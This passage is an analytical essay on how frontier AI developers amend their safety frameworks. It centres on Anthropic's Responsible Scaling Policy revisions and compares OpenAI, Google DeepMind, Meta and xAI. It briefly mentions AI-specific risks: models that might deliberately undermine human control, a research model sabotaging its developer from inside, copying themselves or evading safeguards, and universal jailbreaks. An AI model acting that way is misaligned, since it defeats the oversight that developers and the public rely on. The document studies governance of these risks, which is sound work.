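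The footnote became more important in November 2026, when Anthropic determined, in a securities filing that Zinner quotes, that it had met the automated research threshold. Anthropic's plans for that threshold include "eyes on everything", a goal with a target date of 1 January 2027 in the Roadmap. Read with the footnote, the column only repeats that goal, which was not yet due. GovAI's reading of version 3.0 supports this interpretation, since it describes Anthropic as committed to pursuing the relevant Roadmap goals at this threshold. Without the footnote, a reader could take the column as a set of promises triggered by the threshold and call Anthropic late from 10 November.

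The Roadmap forecasts that Anthropic will have accomplished "most" of its listed goals by the time its systems can automate or dramatically accelerate research. By 19 October, Anthropic had finished its experimental security projects, its red-teaming system and its proposals for policymakers. Two goals, including "eyes on everything", were still open, and it had retired another.

### How other companies word their promises

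OpenAI's framework of April 2025 reads more like a set of requirements, with no separate column for what the industry should do. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

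OpenAI starts from a strict rule that it can relax, while Anthropic starts from a looser one that it will tighten if its competitors do. GovAI finds the same contrast between Anthropic's current policy and earlier versions, which had a strict rule with an escape clause in a footnote. The two designs could lead to the same safeguards in practice, but OpenAI has to justify relaxing a safeguard, whereas Anthropic's critics have to show that the conditions for a stricter one have arisen.

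In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each threshold. It says that some safeguards help society only if other developers adopt them too, and that its own adoption may depend on whether they do. Much of the framework is therefore closer to Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations than to Anthropic's own commitments, although Google DeepMind does not put recommendations and commitments in separate columns.

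Meta's framework of February 2025 has stronger wording but a narrower trigger. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches the critical threshold if it cannot reduce the risk sufficiently. But a model reaches that threshold only if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios that Meta lists, so the promise does not apply if people could do the same with existing tools.

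In August 2025 xAI instead set numerical limits. It said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, such as requests for help with weapons. This promise is among the most precise in the industry, and anyone with the questions could test it. But xAI described many of its other measures as things it planned or might do, and those statements are among the least binding in the industry.

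Meta's promise to stop development uses a stronger verb than anything in Anthropic's policy, but the triggers and exceptions attached to each company's commitments make it much less clear that Meta's promise is stronger overall.

### Who can change a framework

Few frameworks set out a procedure for amendments. Anthropic's is among the most detailed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which must be "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT". The LTBT, or Long-Term Benefit Trust, is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in its changelog.

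| Framework | Who decides on changes | Notice before a change takes effect | Record of changes | Old versions | Transitional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The board, after a proposal by the chief executive and the officer and consultation with the Trust | None required; same-day publication is enough | Changelog promised; redlines for some versions | Online, but Anthropic promises to keep only the current one there | None |
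| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | No period promised | Summary with the new version | No promise | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No named approver; periodic review | No period promised | Blog post with the new version | No promise | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | No named approver; updates expected | No period promised | No promise | No promise | None |
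| xAI, August 2025 | No named approver; updates intended | No period promised | No promise | No promise | None |

The Trust has less power over amendments than over some other decisions. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval to choose outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, and the Trust can demand a review. The board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself. The trustees could object to a weaker promise but could not block it under this clause, though they may influence the board through the directors they elect.

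Anthropic was also free to change its policy without notice, and did so. It announced version 3.0, the complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026, and it took effect the same day. By contrast, vendors had six months' notice of FIPS 140-3. Notice would let employees and outside experts object before a change took effect, but it could also delay a correction that made a policy safer. A developer might therefore sensibly promise notice only for changes that weaken a commitment.

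The changelog is useful but uneven. It lists five changes with reasons for version 3.4, but only links to a separate post for version 3.0. For several versions, it mentions minor edits to style, terminology or formatting without listing them. A reader who wants to be sure that none of these edits altered a promise needs a redline, and Anthropic's version page has none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Anthropic has also begun to explain changes outside the changelog. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

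Old versions of the policy, going back to 2023, remain on Anthropic's website, but the company's promise to keep the policy there covers only the current version. It makes a stronger promise about the Roadmap, whose past editions it "will also keep" available. If the aim is accountability, the stronger promise should apply to the policy, since it contains most of the commitments, while the Roadmap contains goals.

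None of the five frameworks has a transitional rule for models already in training. The gap also affects smaller duties. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed publicly. Suppose it made that determination on 1 March 2027, and a new version allowing 60 days took effect on 15 March. No clause would settle whether the analysis was due on 31 March, under the old rule, or on 30 April, under the new one.

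Anthropic's amendment clause covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy. It does not cover the Roadmap or the Frontier Compliance Framework, the document Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap and its archive

Anthropic's policy requires it to maintain the Roadmap, publish it in redacted form, give updates on whether it achieves the goals, and discuss changes and failures in its Risk Reports. Anthropic would therefore breach the policy by failing to report a missed goal, but not by missing it.

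Changing a goal is less formal than changing the policy. Anthropic shares the unredacted Roadmap with its full-time staff, the board and the Trust, but the policy doesn't require any of them to approve a new target. Between 2 April and 19 October 2026, the company logged twelve updates on six dates. thezvi suspects that Anthropic keeps the goals out of the policy because it updates them often. That would be a fair reason for goals about particular engineering projects, but a promise loses the protection of board approval when Anthropic moves it to the Roadmap.

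Anthropic compensates by keeping an unusually good record of its goals. When it completes or meaningfully modifies a goal, it archives the old text. For each goal, it keeps the original wording, the date, the target, an account of what happened and every rewritten version.

In its policy, Anthropic says it "will strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve it. This rule requires only an effort, and it allows Anthropic to lower a goal for any other reason. But the archive lets outsiders compare the original wording with Anthropic's explanation and judge whether the company followed the rule.

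The experimental security projects were an early test of the rule. In April 2026 Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of one project, an inventory of what an extremely secure research environment would need, by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the target to 30 September, explaining that it had shifted resources to a broader programme of security improvements that it thought would do more for safety. On that account, the delay was a choice between priorities and did not break the rule. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the project, though it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description.

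A goal about Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, is harder to judge. The goal, set in February with a target date of 1 October, was to keep the public text in step with the one Anthropic used internally, check a sample of its training data against it, and test its own methods for detecting misaligned models. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October. It had chosen to stop running the data check routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had also tested its detection methods less extensively than intended, and gave no reason for this. The label "retired" is ambiguous because Anthropic met part of the goal, and readers have to compare the old text with the update to see which part.

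Anthropic had already changed the same goal in July, describing the change as a clarification. It originally planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Under the new wording, the 90 days run from the deployment of a model trained on the updated text. Suppose Anthropic changed its internal text on 1 March and deployed the first model trained on it on 1 June. If "relevant internal updates" meant changes to the text, the public version was due by 30 May under the original wording. Under the new wording, it would be due by 30 August. Anthropic may always have meant the later date, but no one could raise the question without the archived wording.

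Even when a company reports meeting a goal, the published evidence may not cover everything in the original text. For the red-teaming goal, Anthropic reported that its automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. All 24 involved safeguards against biological weapons, so the published evidence does not cover chemical weapons, which the goal also included.

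Anthropic logs small corrections too. In a May copy of the Roadmap, the new deadline is 30 September in the log of updates but 15 September in the list of goals. On 29 July Anthropic corrected the list and recorded that 15 September had been a mistake. Without that record, the correction would have looked the same as a quiet fifteen-day extension.

The arrangement's main weakness is that Anthropic sets the goals, grades itself on them and decides what to redact, which GovAI compares to grading one's own homework. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its Roadmap goals. This would bind the company to effort it controls, even where the result is uncertain.

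### Who decides what the policy means

Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of making "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". These calls are necessary because many duties depend on inexact terms. For example, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If the officer decided that a new model was only somewhat more capable, Anthropic would not have to publish the analysis.

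The same officer also approves decisions about developing and deploying models and handles reports of possible breaches. An officer who wanted to approve a release could therefore interpret a rule leniently instead of asking the board to amend it. Nothing in the policy suggests that any officer has done this, but outsiders would have little way to find out. Anthropic does not promise to publish its interpretations, whereas NIST publishes numbered guidance on its encryption standards.

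Anthropic employees can take a concern to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised procedure, in use internally since February, that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. A Risk Report counts as "significantly redacted" if any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that it is. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board and "may" tell the public.

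In its October 2024 review of its own conduct, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks its policy named for testing whether models could act autonomously. An ambiguous passage could have required Anthropic to amend the policy first. Anthropic counted this among the instances where it had fallen short, and said it intended to clarify ambiguities proactively in future.

### The annual compliance review

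An outside reviewer could examine such readings. Anthropic promises to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it "adhered to this policy's main procedural commitments". The reviewer does not judge whether Anthropic's safety decisions were good. Anthropic made much the same promise in version 2.0, in October 2024, but no such review appears to be public. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish one.

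Outside reviews of a different kind are public. METR has reviewed several Risk Reports, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Such a review may conclude that a report underestimates a danger, but it need not determine whether Anthropic briefed its trustees, handled complaints properly or met its deadlines.

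The policy does not say which version the compliance reviewer should use, so the reviewer would have to choose. If Anthropic makes no further change in December, a review of 2026 would span six versions. Version 2.2 was in force until 23 February, and versions 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 followed before version 3.4 took effect in July. Three of these lasted less than six weeks each.

Read literally, "this policy" could mean the version that contains the sentence, so a reviewer working in December might apply version 3.4 to the whole year. Suppose that Anthropic had issued a Risk Report on 1 June and shared the unredacted text with 250 of a much larger number of employees who had ordinary clearance. Version 3.3, then in force, required it to share the text with all of them, but version 3.4 requires only 200, so applying version 3.4 would wrongly excuse a breach. The reviewer could also wrongly treat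 an undisclosed redaction in the June report as a breach, because version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public report and version 3.3 did not.

Judging each act by the version then in force avoids both errors. Anthropic's 2024 review of itself followed that approach, but version 1.0 had been in force for the whole period, so the review doesn't show how to treat a duty that runs across a change of version, such as the interval between two Risk Reports. The reviewer would also need to know which procedural commitments are the "main" ones, and Anthropic provides no list. If the officer supplied the list and chose the version, the company would be setting the terms of its own review. A published review could at least show those choices by stating, for each duty, the date of the conduct and the version the reviewer applied.

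## Announced revisions that replace a promise with a weaker one

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic told the public that it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and openly explained why. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened some of their promises in 2025. Each company published a dated document, so it is clear which text was in force on a particular day. The dispute is over whether a company can fairly replace a firm promise with a looser one, and whether the original promise was as firm as it looked.

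### What Anthropic gave up in version 3.0

In version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise covered the risk from Anthropic's own models and did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic matched sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), to capability thresholds. A model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction needed ASL-3, which protects against misuse and theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic expected more dangerous models to need ASL-4, which would also protect the model weights from states.

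Anthropic had not worked out ASL-4 in detail, but it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. It wrote that it believed the safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It also committed to treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

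Even then, the promise allowed Anthropic to use adequate stopgap measures instead of halting immediately. If a model needed ASL-3 and the safeguards were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | No training or deployment unless interim measures keep the risk acceptable | No general duty to wait; a duty to delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
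| Protecting weights from theft by states | Expected at the higher thresholds | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | Threshold removed |
| Weapons covered by the thresholds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Going ahead because competitors pose similar risks | A footnote allows it, if Anthropic also presses the US government to regulate | Allowed, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report |

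Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, as GovAI points out, but gave up promises about safeguards it had yet to build. In return, it took on new reporting duties, including Risk Reports that also cover some models it uses only internally. In them, Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

Appendix A can require a delay in two scenarios, when the developer has a clear lead and when its competitors are all careful. These preserve part of the old promise but leave a gap. Suppose a developer with the same policy has trained a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If two competitors also have such a model, and one is careful and the other reckless, neither scenario applies and the developer may go ahead.

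It might have gone ahead under version 2.2 as well, because of the footnote in the table. According to GovAI, this exception had widened since version 1.0, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

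The versions differ most when the developer does not know how careful its competitors are, a situation Anthropic expects to be common. Version 2.2 required a developer in that situation to wait, while version 3.0 allows it to proceed.

Both scenarios also apply only to models that could accelerate research on that scale, so they leave out some dangerous models. A model might help an expert team design a weapon far deadlier than COVID-19 without being much use in AI research. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 for a model of roughly this kind. Under version 3.0, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses, and neither scenario would require it to delay.

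### Anthropic's collective-action argument

Anthropic justified the change by describing a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers were careful but one developer gains little by being careful alone. It argued that because the total risk depends on every frontier developer, one developer pausing while the others carry on could leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

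Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that month that he doubted it made sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor quotes the remark in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic also described what had gone wrong with the original plan. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, governments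 had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

Anthropic's other reason was that it might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that SL5, the strictest of the report's five security levels, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

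The RAND evidence supports only part of the change. In version 3.0, Anthropic also moved protection "roughly in line with" SL4, the level below, from its own promises to its recommendations for the industry. SL4 could be possible even though SL5 is not. Anthropic could reply that even SL4 would cost a company far more than its competitors were paying, but that is an argument about cost, not feasibility. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated belief in version 2.2 that the safeguards were achievable with enough investment.

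GovAI also argues that the revision should make Anthropic's risk assessments more candid, regardless of what competitors do. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The revision removes that incentive. This is a real advantage, but it comes from making the assessment matter less, and a company that faces no penalty for admitting a danger may also feel less pressure to reduce it.

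### Whether the original promise was unconditional

Critics had believed Anthropic's original promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind, and some had concluded from discussions with its staff that the promise was binding. In their view, people chose jobs and decided which policies to support partly because of that promise. The critics had expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards as it learned more, but not to drop the promise.

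Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He also thanks Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep the promises.

Defenders of the change reply that the promise always had conditions. Anthropic could amend the policy at any time, and the footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. GovAI accepts that the footnote made every commitment conditional in principle, but says Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct that impression. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, makes a similar concession in a passage GovAI quotes, where he describes the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause as the biggest change in the new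 version.

The defence combines two different kinds of condition, the test in the footnote and Anthropic's general power to amend the policy. To rely on the footnote, Anthropic would have had to argue in public that a particular competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a particular threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 it instead used its power to amend, which required no such showing. If a general power to amend makes a promise conditional, then every commitment in every framework is conditional in the same way, and calling this one conditional does not show how firm it was.

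On the fairest reading, Anthropic made a firm promise with a specific exception, then withdrew the promise without relying on the exception. It did not breach version 2.2 by replacing it. But people who had relied on the promise had grounds for complaint, because little in the main text warned them that Anthropic might drop its central promise before the exception applied.

### Amodei's defence and Anthropic's later restraint

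The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, published nine criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces them. One was that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk when it adopted version 3.0 of its policy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied on 21 October and agreed that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, including a draft bill it had shared with Congress. He did not count the policy rewrite among the three, and defended it as necessary for flexibility.

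Most of Amodei's reply was about what Anthropic had done. He listed nine decisions that had cost the company money but made AI safer, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The most striking was to delay the general release of its Mythos-class models. Anthropic first had them in February but waited until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access to just a few partner organisations, for defensive security work. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

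This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model without having promised to, but weaker evidence about the policy. Version 2.2 had at least listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment, and Anthropic removed that entry in version 3.0. The delay, its most expensive act of caution that spring, therefore concerned a danger for which its policy no longer had a threshold. An outsider could not have predicted the delay from the policy, or used the policy to object if Anthropic had released the models in March.

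By then Amodei had also taken the collective-action argument in a new direction, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In the November sequel, he announced a small unilateral step. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

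In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that AI systems improving their successors might need six more generations to reach the level he fears, in which case the waiting periods would total only 84 days.

The waiting period is also easy to withdraw. Amodei announced it in an essay and called it an experiment, so it isn't covered by Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy, which requires board approval and a changelog entry. Still, it commits Anthropic to hold back regardless of what competitors do, and it came nine months after Kaplan doubted that such promises made sense. Anthropic seems to accept unilateral restraint when the sacrifice is small and known in advance. The old promise set no limit on the sacrifice, because a pause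 could have lasted for years.

### What version 2.2 still governs

Version 2.2 is still the standard for judging what Anthropic did between 14 May 2025 and 23 February 2026. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, though it said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Anthropic dropped that threshold two weeks later, but whether its judgement was right still depends on the old wording, which required a written case about the risks of misalignment for a model that crossed the threshold.

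The Mythos-class models are a harder case. If Anthropic had them in February, it almost certainly began training them under version 2.2. If Anthropic had kept that version in force for models whose training had already begun, the old promise would have applied to them until their general release in June. But version 3.0 has no transitional rule, so by default version 2.2 covers the training before 24 February and later versions cover everything after that date.

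The old text also helps readers interpret the new one. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its "ASL-3 protections" and lists some of them, but it set out the full ASL-3 standard in earlier versions. Readers therefore need the superseded document to judge whether a later safeguard is weaker than ASL-3, although it now serves as evidence of what the term meant and no longer creates duties of its own.

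### Honesty about constraints and the risk of imitation

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They set out three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, falling behind as a result. It could have left the promise in place and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will not follow.

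Their conclusion depends on their openly stated prediction that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If they are right, the old promise was misleading and the public is better off without it. But a promise is most useful when its maker no longer wants to keep it, and a company could use the same reasoning to drop any commitment just as it became burdensome. The timing counts in Anthropic's favour, since it says it made the change before reaching the levels where the promise would have been hardest to keep.

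GovAI also sees drawbacks in the change. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted more scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will not have the same effect. GovAI thinks that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic is doing less than its own argument calls for. It suggests that Anthropic could have promised to get board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level.

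GovAI also worries that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken their promises without adding Risk Reports or a Roadmap. That could still happen, but a year before Anthropic's revision, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made their promises depend just as openly on what competitors do.

### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

OpenAI replaced its 2023 Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and kept the title. The 2023 text covered four kinds of risk, including persuasion, meaning a model's ability to change what people believe or do. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would no longer test models for this risk before release. It would instead rely on its terms of service to restrict their use in political campaigns and lobbying, and watch for violations after release.

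Specialists disagreed about whether this mattered. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said that persuasion could be dangerous for children and people living under authoritarian governments. An anonymous safety researcher at another organisation found the change reasonable, arguing that persuasion is hard to measure before release and is a less clear-cut risk than a model helping someone build a weapon.

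Anthropic recognised persuasion as a risk in a footnote to version 2.2 but said it did not understand the risk well enough to make commitments about it. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed its persuasion category. Difficulty of measurement therefore only partly explains OpenAI's decision, because Google DeepMind faced the same difficulty and still set a threshold.

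OpenAI also changed its rule for releasing models. The 2023 text barred the release of any model that scored above "medium" after safeguards, so OpenAI could release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards lowered its score enough. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI classifies a model by its abilities and then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Goldman and Kahn contrast OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models with its earlier refusal to release anything above "medium", but the difference is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied after safeguards. The new method makes it clearer how dangerous the underlying model is, but it replaces a stated maximum score with a judgement about whether the safeguards are enough.

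Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to another change. OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had further training for a particular purpose. A developer that tests only the original model can miss abilities that emerge later. Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that the company had updated the framework and noted that nothing strictly required it to. OpenAI published the revision openly, but a developer can announce a new version and still leave readers to find a particular deletion by comparing the two versions.

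The clause that drew the most criticism allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must meet the conditions already described, including publicly acknowledging the adjustment and judging that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

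That last condition limits how far OpenAI can go in a single step. But if a competitor releases a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI would need only slightly stronger ones to meet it. The condition about overall risk would then be the main constraint, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met that condition. Outsiders could confidently check only the public acknowledgement. Anthropic's footnote in version 2.0 set no minimum based on the competitor's safeguards, but it did require Anthropic to press the US government to regulate.

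Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the company was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saw an accelerating race to the bottom. Others commended OpenAI for publishing the document at all and for putting more emphasis on models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the openness was useful, but said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems began to pose it.

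Marcus goes too far, because the clause requires OpenAI to admit what it is doing, and a company that wanted complete freedom would have left that requirement out. He is right, though, that the clause changes what people can rely on. Before April 2025, readers could predict OpenAI's minimum safeguards from its own framework, but now they also have to know what the least careful frontier developer has released.

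OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April 2025, one day after the revision, and described their system card as the first under the new framework. It must have trained both models while the 2023 text was in force. OpenAI had scored an earlier model, o1, as a medium risk for persuasion in December 2024, but the new framework did not require a persuasion score for o3. A transitional rule could have kept the persuasion category for models already close to release.

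The 2023 text still governs the releases OpenAI made under it, and readers need it to understand the older system cards. A "medium" score for persuasion is hard to interpret without the 2023 definition, since the 2025 framework has neither the category nor a medium level.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has strengthened some parts of its Frontier Safety Framework and weakened others at the same time. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model approached a threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from crossing the threshold without them.

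In February 2025, the company replaced the fixed testing intervals with a plan to test its most powerful models regularly. It had previously said it would put deployment or development of a dangerous model on hold, or take an equivalent measure, but now wrote that its response "may involve" doing so. The same version added that the company's adoption of the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures.

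That version was stronger in other respects. Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each threshold and set out, for the first time, an approach to models that might deliberately undermine human control. In September 2025 it added the manipulation threshold and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Over these revisions, the framework came to cover more risks, but the verbs in its commitments became weaker.

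The superseded versions matter mainly for judging particular models. For instance, Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, so the February 2025 text applies to the release. A critic could not fault the company for missing a three-month test that spring, because the company had already withdrawn that interval. The May 2024 text would still apply to any tests due before February.

In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it could not sufficiently reduce a critical risk. When Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it said it had tested the model under an updated and renamed version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The tests covered the risk of people losing control of a model, whereas the 2025 framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

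Changing a framework's title, unlike changing its version number, makes it harder to see that one document has replaced another. A reader who finds Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework may assume that its promise to stop development is still in force, and one who starts from the 2026 document may not realise that it had a predecessor. The IETF deals with this by marking both documents whenever one replaces another. Without such a notice, readers have to work out that the 2025 text applies to models such as Llama 4, released in April 2025, and that the renamed 2026 document applies to Muse Spark.

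## Changing a requirement as a model approaches it

Anthropic could defend version 3.0 by saying that it withdrew its promise before the promise became hard to keep. That defence is not available to a company that rewrites a requirement days before a launch, or as its own measurements approach a threshold. The rewrite may still be right, because developers often discover a requirement's flaws when they first have to apply it. Honest corrections therefore tend to come at the same time as convenient ones. Anthropic changed a security standard at such a time in May 2025, and two capability thresholds in 2026. OpenAI began rewriting its whole framework in August 2026, as one of its models neared the framework's highest level.

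### The insider rule and Claude Opus 4

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out, and its policy required it to treat such a model as if it had crossed it.

The revision changed whom ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing the model's weights. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

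The term "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The only insiders the standard still covers are "basic" ones, who have neither kind of access. Anthropic put this definition in a footnote, while the main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers it must guard against.

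Anthropic gave a reason for each danger that called for ASL-3 security. For weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much. For models that automate research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require anyone to steal the model.

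The argument about research holds up, but the one about weapons is weaker because the number of people who could steal the weights matters less than what happens after a theft. A single employee who posted the weights online would give a model without safeguards to everyone with the hardware to run it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected soon after the launch that Anthropic had weakened its security requirement at the last minute. He pointed out that outsiders did not know how many employees could get access to systems that process weights, and guessed that the share might be high. He also doubted that Anthropic could protect the weights from criminal gangs, which the standard still covers, without protecting them from insiders, since hackers commonly take over employees' accounts. Finally, he worried that the change would weaken oversight. Employees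 can judge their company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves, but that test is less useful once the standard no longer covers them.

Anthropic could still have launched Opus 4 without meeting the old standard. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve interim measures that give "the same level of assurance", such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and they must share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If no interim measure is good enough, Anthropic must delete the weights and pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard is in place. Failing to meet the standard could therefore have delayed Anthropic's next models as well as Opus 4, and narrowing it made a pause less likely.

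Version 2.2 was in force on 22 May, so under the default rule Anthropic broke no promise by relying on it. But Anthropic must have begun training Opus 4 under an earlier version, and if the version in force at the start of training were binding, it would have had to meet the wider standard. It might have met that standard too, but outsiders have no way to tell, so they cannot say whether the launch depended on the revision.

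### Doubling the pace of AI progress

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated research more than once since it replaced the old research thresholds in version 3.0. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons that probably involve the automation of research.

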